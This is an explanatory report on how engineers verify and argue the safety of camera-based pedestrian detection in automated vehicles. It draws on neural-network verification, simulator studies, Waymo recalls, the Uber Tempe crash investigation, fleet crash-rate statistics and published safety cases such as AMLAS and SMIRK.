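The method comes with a proof that the car stays safe, but the proof holds only if the true state is always inside the set that the method calculates. The method failed in 12 cases, and in all of them the true state was outside that set. The team had learned the sets from about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states, and on new data the sets contained the true state only 91.2% of the time.

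The proof also assumes that a command safe in one state is safe in any less dangerous state. This is reasonable for braking but doubtful for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane and one near the right edge need opposite corrections.

### What researchers can prove about the network itself

A contract sets bounds on the video model's errors without examining its calculations, which formal verification does examine. A typical proof shows that the network's answer for one image stays the same under any change to the pixels, as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Verification programs calculate upper and lower limits for the values in each layer, and split the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose.

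*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that current verification programs try to solve. One set uses vision transformers, a common type of image network, cut down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The images are 32 pixels square, and each colour value may change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The program has 100 seconds per image. Other sets include traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.7 million parameters and an image classifier with 138 million, for which the organisers set only 18 problems.

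Detectors are harder to verify because they output many boxes as well as labels. According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification does not yet work for large detection models and datasets. Randomised smoothing, which combines a detector's outputs on many noisy copies of an image, can provide guarantees for boxes and classes, but only for limited changes to the pixels. Video adds another difficulty. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that many important requirements concern time, such as the requirement that a hidden object continues to exist, but the methods for image networks ignore time.

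Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a decision boundary can differ on real hardware. More importantly, a proof does not establish that the network's original answer was right. If the network overlooks a pedestrian in one image, the verification program may prove that it also overlooks that pedestrian in every slightly altered copy.

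Proving that a network finds pedestrians in general would require defining "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values. A pedestrian may appear as a dark shape under an umbrella or a head above a parked car, and no known formula separates all such images from the rest. *CAMUS* (2019) notes that every grid of numbers in the right range is technically an image, but that nobody can describe which ones make sense. Requirements about the output are easier to write. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) proposes a formal language for conditions on detected objects over time, such as that a pedestrian must keep a consistent class. Testers still need people or other sensors to establish what was there.

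*CAMUS* proposes using a simulator to supply the missing definition. When a simulator places a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and draws the image, the correct answer is known, and a proof can cover the simulator and the network together. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a learned image generator for the same purpose. The 2026 competition included problems in which one network draws a vehicle at a given distance and another estimates the distance from the image. A competing program must prove that the estimate stays within a narrow range. This property is close to the conformance condition of a contract, but the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, which are at most 64 pixels square.

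### Simulated roads and real ones

Most of the evidence in this section comes from simulators, whose images and road users differ from real ones. How a simulator draws people can change whether a model detects them. *AETHER* (2026) describes a test environment that inserts pedestrians into scenes reconstructed from real drives. UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, detected 69% of the inserted pedestrians with one of the environment's rendering components and 54% without it.

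The behaviour of simulated pedestrians affects test results, as does their appearance. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares CARLA's standard pedestrians with a model closer to human behaviour. The standard pedestrians were in collisions in 23.3% of runs and the new ones in 7.5%, which is still above the real rate. A developer who used the standard pedestrians could blame the car for collisions that real people would have avoided.

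Simulators can also err in the other direction, making a planner look safer than it is by leaving out collisions that should occur. Some developers now use world models as simulators. These are networks that generate video of what will happen next. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) sets out a check for missing collisions. Reviewers start the model half a second before a real accident and see whether the video shows the collision. If it doesn't, they record what the video shows instead, such as the other road user swerving or fading from view.

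Developers can answer the objection partly with checks like this one and partly by repeating a sample of simulated tests on a track and comparing the results. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports delayed and missing detections in two real drives, at 10 and 25 mph, that resembled those in its simulations, and concludes that the simulations accurately reflect real conditions. Two drives are too few to support that conclusion. They show that such failures also happen outside the simulator, but not that they happen equally often there. A stronger test would be to predict the results of many track runs, including surprising ones such as the failure to brake for reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's experiment.

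Developers can also avoid using simulated images. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) discusses perception error models, which imitate a perception system's mistakes without simulating its sensors in detail. If developers measure how often and for how long a video model misses real cyclists, they can insert misses with the same pattern into a simulation. This tests the planner against realistic errors even if the simulated street looks crude.

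### Where the bound comes from

The objection to contracts is that the proof depends on an error bound that engineers usually estimate from data. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) makes this criticism of earlier work, whose simplified models of perception had been tested only on samples. It proposes modelling the camera's geometry mathematically, and applies this to aircraft landing on a runway. The approach is unlikely to transfer easily to pedestrians, who do not have a fixed, known shape as a runway does.

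Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, accept that the bound is uncertain and combine the proof with a statistical test of its assumptions. So far they have evaluated this on an artificial perception model and a standard toy problem in which a car has to climb a hill. Related work on statistical guarantees for detectors, such as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), could supply the bounds.

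In the braking example, test data can put an upper limit on the collision rate. Suppose testers record 3,000 independent approaches to pedestrians, and the distance estimate stays within 10% throughout every one. They can then be 95% confident that the estimate breaks this bound in fewer than 1 approach in 1,000. If the brakes and the pedestrian behave as the proof assumes, a collision can happen only when the bound is broken, so the collision rate is also below 1 in 1,000, with the same confidence.

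These figures apply only to conditions like those in the sample, so fog or a new city requires new data. Testers can collect it without waiting for crashes or near misses, because every ordinary approach to a pedestrian tests the bound. A vehicle with lidar can record an accurate distance to compare with the camera's estimate. The comparison would have to include pedestrians the camera missed, since leaving them out would make the bound look more reliable than it is.

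## What recalls, crash investigations and crash rates show

Vehicles in service also fail in ways that nobody thought to test. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe it to NHTSA in a recall report, which the regulator publishes. A robotaxi operator owns its cars, so it usually carries out a recall by updating their software or restricting where they drive. Recall reports often explain a failure in more detail than companies publish about their tests, but they give the manufacturer's own view of the cause.

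### Waymo and school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for these buses and then drove on too early.

According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

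The cars were already yielding to the buses, so their software must have detected the buses and very likely recognised the signals. The error arose in prediction, and the planner's priorities turned it into an illegal manoeuvre. A rule about the car's behaviour could have prevented the manoeuvre, but a video model with a perfect mean average precision (mAP) would not have, and neither would expert rules about the model's labels. Waymo made this kind of fix by updating the software so that it no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals.

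Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. The company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 driving systems, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It also said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

That ability reduces the risk, but a bus can hide a child until the last moment. NHTSA had opened its first investigation in October after a driverless Waymo stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, passing close to students who were getting off.

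### More incidents after the fix

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped buses. An Austin school district video from 1 December 2025 shows a bus flashing its red lights for nearly a minute before a Waymo passes it, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Days later, Waymo still considered its fixes sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

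A later case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, is examining an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

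The car behaved safely until it requested remote assistance. Its software was apparently uncertain about the bus's signals, which is a problem of event recognition, but the remote assistant made the decisive error. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No" or how well the assistant could see the bus. Developers often count remote assistance as a safeguard against uncertain perception, but here it led a car that was correctly waiting to drive on. A stricter design could require a second confirmation before the car overrides its own reason for stopping.

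On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo finished updating the cars. The Austin district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

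NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fix reduced the rate. Waymo had widely deployed the faulty release for only about two months before it finished the fix, and the period since then is much longer. If, for example, there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 40 in the next eight, two thirds would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to five. NHTSA's finding does show that the fix did not end the behaviour.

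Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, specifies that it meant school-bus citations. The lack of citations is a good sign, but schools close for the summer, and police issue a citation only if somebody reports an illegal pass or a camera records it. An operator could provide better evidence by searching its own recordings for every encounter with a stopped school bus.

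Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses. Only one of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus on 12 January was the Waymo under investigation. Education Week (2026) also describes videos of human drivers passing buses alongside automated cars. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall. The comparison is relevant to whether robotaxis increase the danger to children, but the UN rules are based on a competent and careful driver, who would not pass a stopped bus.

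### Closed lanes, hidden officers and flooded roads

Waymo has also recalled its cars twice for driving into closed parts of freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

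Waymo updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. In another incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

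California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and on 19 November filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. Its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, which narrows the operational design domain (ODD) without correcting the fault.

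The other recall filed that day concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before filing the recall. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that officers sometimes need drivers to ignore the normal rules, so a car can't fall back on the traffic lights when it loses sight of the person directing traffic. It has to retain the instruction and determine how long it applies, which a benchmark that scores hand signals frame by frame would not test.

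Flooding led to a recall of 3,791 Waymo systems in May 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, in San Antonio according to Transport Topics. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down but still drove in. As with the closed lanes, Waymo first restricted where and when the cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), states that the permanent remedy was still under development.

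An earlier recall covered 1,212 systems that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. According to NHTSA, Waymo had updated the systems by December 2024 and filed the recall in May 2025.

The public explanations allow only a rough sorting of these failures:

| Failure | Most likely source | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | Detection or event recognition | Whether the software missed the signs or misunderstood them |
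| Cones in the Bay Area | Event recognition, planning or both | How many cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and how many gave priority to another hazard |
| Closed lanes, October and November | Cannot be determined | Waymo refers only to "unusual circumstances" |
| Hidden traffic officer | Event recognition or planning | Whether the software lost track of the officer or decided that the instruction no longer applied |
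| Flooded road | Planning | Whether the software also underestimated the depth |
| Chains and gates | Detection or planning | Whether the cars detected the barriers before hitting them |

None of these cases is clearly a failure to detect a pedestrian or a cyclist. This may be because Waymo's lidar and radar detect most of the people its cameras miss, or because a recall requires a pattern of failures, and an occasional missed pedestrian who steps back in time doesn't leave one. The recalls are therefore good evidence that recognising a person or vehicle is not enough for safe driving, but they provide only weak evidence of how often a video model misses one.

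A crash can also happen when perception works as well as it can. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA reports that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. According to Waymo, the child had minor injuries and the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. If the child was hidden until the last moment, a better detector might have made little difference. It remains unclear whether the planner should have chosen a lower speed near a school at drop-off time.

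### How a changing label contributed to a death in Tempe

The best public record of a perception failure concerns a test car from Uber, the ride-hailing company. On the night of 18 March 2018, it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB's 2019 accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs how the system classified her and what path it predicted:

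| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
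| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate a speed, so it usually assumed that the object was standing still. When the label stayed the same long enough, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. Under either assumption, it did not predict that the woman would cross in front of the car. Radar made the first detection and lidar the later ones, so this was not a failure of a video model, but a system that relies on cameras could fail in the same way.

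The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second. With the 0.5-second reaction time and 6 m/s² braking rate used in earlier examples, it needed about 43 metres to stop, so it had to start reacting at least 2.2 seconds before impact. The sensors had detected Herzberg more than three seconds before that deadline. A system that kept her earlier positions could have detected that she was moving steadily across the road, however it classified her.

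The software didn't recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to give the system time to check for a false alarm and the safety driver time to take over. The system began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

A correct label might not have been enough either. The NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software so that a tracked object keeps its history when its label changes, and it removed the delay.

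The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of safety drivers among the contributing factors. A detection score would have counted some frames before the crash as correct because the system had detected an object in the right place. To catch the fault, testers would have had to measure how often labels changed and what the predictor did after each change.

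### Investigations of camera-based driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, relies on cameras without lidar to cross-check them, so its failures are more relevant to video models than Waymo's. But they are harder to interpret, because the supervising driver may prevent many of the system's errors from causing a crash.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to assess whether the cars' driver-assistance system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. This is close to out-of-distribution detection, although glare is common enough that developers should also include it in the training data.

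NHTSA opened a second investigation in October 2025, covering traffic violations by Teslas in a population of about 2.9 million cars. It had six reports of cars that ran a red light with the system engaged and then crashed. Drivers had also complained that the system did not correctly detect and display the state of a traffic light. The display can help locate the fault. If it showed green while the light was red, the error arose in event recognition or earlier. If it showed red and the car drove on, the fault was probably in the planner rather than the video model.

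The reports do not show how common either error is, because they do not include the number of red lights or foggy miles that the cars handled correctly. They also do not show that lidar, which cannot read a traffic light, would have prevented the red-light crashes.

### Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

Crash rates include the trips on which nothing went wrong, which recalls and investigations leave out because they start from failures. The most detailed published comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed driving without a safety driver up to the end of January 2025. They took the crashes from reports to NHTSA and the mileage from Waymo, then estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over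 the same distance, in the same cities and on similar roads.

Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (interval 87% to 99%). They also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists, and both of these reductions were statistically significant.

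Insurance data give a similar result. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. The researchers came from Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, so this study is not independent of Waymo either. But because it uses insurance claims, it doesn't depend on people reporting minor crashes to the police, which they often don't do.

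Waymo has driven much further since then. NHTSA reported that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. Even if that rate stayed the same, the total would reach about 240 million miles by the end of November 2026. Rivers notes that Waymo now puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Only a very large error in the human benchmark could account for a reduction of 80% or 90%. The result does not automatically apply to freeways, which Kusano and colleagues left out. It also comes from vehicles with lidar, radar, detailed maps and remote assistance. A company citing it as evidence for a camera-only car would have to show that its own system fails no more often than Waymo's entire set of sensors.

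The average human driver is also a lower standard than it may seem, because human crash rates include crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A driverless fleet could beat that average and still have crashes that a competent and careful driver would avoid.

### How many miles are enough

A simple formula gives the most that a crash-free record can prove. Suppose serious events happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is e⁻ʳⁿ. If r were so high that this chance was only 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so testers use that value of r as an upper limit:

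e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If no events occur in n miles, an analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per mile. Earlier calculations applied the same rule to encounters. For example, it takes 3,000 approaches with no distance error beyond the bound to show that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches.

US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. To show that a fleet's rate is no higher, an operator would need 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. If deaths occur, the distance increases:

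| Deaths | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 525 million |

Waymo's total is now close to the first figure, but its vehicles have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. An analyst has to decide in advance whether to count such crashes. Leaving them out because the Waymo was not at fault would make the comparison unfair, since the human rate includes deaths in crashes where one driver was blameless.

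Proving that a fleet is better than human drivers can take far longer. If its true fatality rate were 20% lower, an operator would need to log about 12 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. At two million miles a week, that would take more than a century. A much safer fleet would need fewer miles, which is one reason Waymo's large reductions in injuries reached significance quickly.

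Pedestrian deaths are rarer still, at about 0.22 per 100 million miles in 2023. To show that it matches that rate, an operator would need more than 1.3 billion miles without killing a pedestrian. Researchers therefore compare injury crashes, which are frequent enough, and assume that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths. This is plausible, but fatal crashes involve high speeds and drunk drivers more often than minor crashes do, so the two rates may not fall by the same proportion.

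The formula also assumes that events are independent, and the freeway incidents show how this can fail. Seven Waymos drove into construction zones in the Bay Area on the same day. Human drivers differ in experience and attention, so a confusing row of cones misleads only some of them, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones. Ten thousand trips down one street are therefore weaker evidence than trips down ten thousand different streets.

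### When the software changes

A driving record is evidence about the software in use at the time. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not have revealed the school-bus fault, because the release that caused it dates from 20 August.

Suppose an operator counted only the miles driven with the latest release. Waymo's faulty version had been in wide use for about seven weeks before the company began to install the fix. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have covered 14 million miles. With no deaths, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 3 / 14 million, or about 21 deaths per 100 million miles. That is roughly 18 times the human rate, so seven weeks without a death would be very weak evidence about the rate of fatal crashes.

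Discarding all the miles driven before an update would be too strict, because most updates change a small part of the software. A fix to the back-seat display, for example, should not invalidate the evidence about braking. Operators can replay recorded drives and simulated scenarios with the new version, then examine every case in which it behaves differently. If it brakes at the same moment as the old version in a million recorded encounters with pedestrians, much of the old evidence about pedestrians still applies.

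But the school-bus fault shows how hard it is to decide which evidence an update affects. The feature that made the cars move on had not caused this behaviour until it interacted with the new predictions. An engineer who reviewed only the changed part might have found that its predictions were better on average, and might have had no reason to think of buses. Replaying recorded drives would have revealed the fault only if the drives included stopped buses and the replay ran long enough to show the car setting off again.

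Retraining a video model gives it new weights, which can change its output for any image, so the developer cannot limit the review to the parts that changed. Evidence from the previous version is still a good reason to expect similar performance, but the developer has to test that expectation for each important group of situations.

### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with its school-bus violations. The recall report lists 12 citations over about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would take almost 90 years to cover that distance. None of the incidents caused a collision, so they did not affect the crash rate.

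Even if the illegal school bus passes had caused injuries, the overall crash rate would barely have changed. In an invented example, human drivers would have 20 serious crashes over a certain distance and a driverless fleet has three. The fleet also illegally passes 100 stopped school buses, and one pass in 500 seriously injures a child. This adds an average of 0.2 crashes, so the fleet's total rises to 3.2 and its reduction compared with human drivers falls from 85% to 84%.

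On these figures, taking the fleet off the road while engineers correct the fault would lead to more crashes overall, because passengers would go back to human drivers. That is an argument for letting the fleet keep driving, but the benefit would go mostly to passengers and other road users, while the added risk would fall on children at bus stops. An operator could avoid the choice by keeping its cars away from school buses when children are travelling, much as Waymo did with flooded roads and freeways.

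To measure the added risk, an operator would have to divide the number of illegal passes by the number of stopped buses its cars met. Waymo's recall report gives the citations but not the number of buses. Twelve illegal passes would be a rare lapse if the cars had met 100,000 stopped buses, but would mean they had not learned the rule if they had met only 200. After a fix, the cars would have to wait correctly for 30,000 stopped buses in a row to show with 95% confidence that they illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000.

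## Combining the evidence in a safety case

In a safety case, developers set out what they claim, what evidence they have, and why the claim follows from it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians in time", evidence as a record that establishes facts, such as a test report, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two. For example, a record of 30,000 correct stops for school buses would support a claim about school buses, but not one about cyclists or next month's software.

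The reasoning also depends on assumptions. For example, a low miss rate in a test supports a claim about the road only if the test encounters resemble real ones. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain that developers state such assumptions openly because the argument is valid only where the assumptions are true. Engineers often draw the whole case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. They put the main claim at the top and split it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly with evidence.

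### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues developed AMLAS, the University of York's method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. Developers work through its six stages while they build the model, and each stage produces one branch of the tree. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with the stop-sign detector that Hawkins also used.

| Stage | What developers have to show | In the stop-sign example |
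|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component has the right safety requirements | It must find stop signs early enough for the car to stop |
| Requirements | The model's targets reflect those requirements | Mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| Data | The images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The images are German, so the team removes signs that UK roads don't have |
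| Learning | The choice of model is sound | Training starts from a network built for an automated truck |
| Verification | The model meets its targets on new data | Independent testers add hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
| Deployment | It still meets them in the vehicle | The team repeats the tests after compressing the network for the car's computer |

The scoping stage assumes that the vehicle's engineers have already found the right requirements. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, show how this assumption can fail. They analysed a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that perception software judges suitable. Because the driver remains responsible, an analysis of malfunctions gave the feature the lowest rating,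 which requires only ordinary quality management. But an analysis of what could happen if the software misjudged the road found a risk of severe injury. A team that relied on the first analysis would have given the perception software no safety requirement, so an AMLAS case would have had no such requirement to address.

The requirements stage contains a reasoning error. The detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. To justify the mAP target, Paterson and colleagues propose showing that a box too inaccurate for the target also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. They need to show the reverse, that any box outside the 1.2-metre limit also fails the mAP target. Suppose the car estimates distance from the size of the box, and the box around a sign 80 metres away is 2% too small in both width and height. Its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is 0.96, but the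 estimated distance is 81.6 metres. The detector would get full credit at the usual overlap threshold but break the 1.2-metre limit.

The example also limits false stop signs to less than 1% of frames. At 10 frames a second, that would still allow up to six false signs a minute, so the safety case has to show that later software removes them.

Paterson and colleagues supply each branch of the tree as a template with blanks to fill in. They warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. They also list open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics for a model and how to justify the requirements for its data.

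### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and publishes the code, the data and the complete safety case. SMIRK exists only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, rejects detections that look unlike the training data, and the car brakes only if the detection passes.

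The team kept the operational design domain (ODD) as small as possible. It covers rural single-lane roads with a 70 km/h speed limit, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, the safety case required 34 documents and other items of evidence.

The requirements came largely from Gauerhof and colleagues' pedestrian detector. Borg and colleagues filled one of the gaps in that work by stating the number of frames over which to count misses. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the system may miss the pedestrian at most once. They trained the detector on just three simulated people, two men and a woman. Engineers from a separate company led the final tests on about 209,000 images showing a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker and simple shapes such as pyramids.

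| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The filter solved that problem but raised the share of sequences with repeated misses to 2.3%, more than twice the limit, so neither version meets all the requirements as written. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets them all, because their results table uses a limit of 3% for these sequences. They don't explain the difference.

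The extra misses were also concentrated on one person. With the filter, the number of missed images rose from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman but from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker. All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres, where braking matters most. The filter apparently rejected the worker as unfamiliar because nobody in the training data wore similar clothes. The average miss rate didn't reveal the problem because it was still well within its limit.

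Misses also came in runs. Within 80 metres, the filtered system missed the pedestrian in about 2% of images. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more, but 2.3% did.

The team then tested the whole braking system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and braking had almost no effect before impact. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape.

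Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They have not analysed how well the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contained only what someone had added, so they did not test whether SMIRK would brake for a shadow, a poster or a deer. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature and every shape had a cruder one, which may have affected the results. The anomaly filter was unreliable within 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range.

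Several teams have since built on this work. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists later safety cases for the part of the open-source Apollo system that predicts other vehicles' paths, and for small research vehicles that learn by trial and error. It also cites a continuously updated case for Level 4 driving. Researchers have begun to use language models to draft safety cases and look for gaps in them.

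### An argument for one claim

A manufacturer may claim that its vehicle will stop for a pedestrian at a crossing. Nobody can prove that it always will, so the claim needs a limit. For example, the manufacturer could claim that the vehicle will fail to stop in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters within its ODD where braking could have prevented a collision. The table lists what must be true for the claim to hold, which evidence can support it and what remains a matter of judgement.

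| What has to be true | Main evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The target is strict enough | Hazard analysis and crash statistics | How much risk is acceptable |
| The system finds the pedestrian in time | Benchmark recall by distance, and misses counted over whole encounters | Whether the recordings resemble the planned roads |
| It recognises that the person is crossing or about to | Benchmark scores for each action, with labels checked against expert rules | What counts as "about to" |
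| The labels do not contradict each other | Proof that the output obeys the rules | Whether the rules are true and complete |
| Detection and recognition also work at night, in rain and for children | Tests under changed conditions | Whether the list of conditions is complete |
| The planner and brakes respond in time | Perception contract, closed-loop simulation and track tests | Whether simulated pedestrians behave like real ones |
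| The vehicle keeps stopping in service | Road record and monitoring | How much of the record still counts after an update |

Every row in the table relies on judgement, some more than others. The proof about labels is the strongest evidence, but it supports one of the less important steps. The acceptable risk and the list of conditions matter more, and neither has a proof.

Engineers can divide the permitted failures among the steps. Of the 10 failures allowed per 100,000 encounters, they might assign five to late detection, two to wrong action labels, two to planning and braking, and one to situations that nobody listed. The total failure rate cannot exceed the sum of these four rates, even if the failures are correlated.

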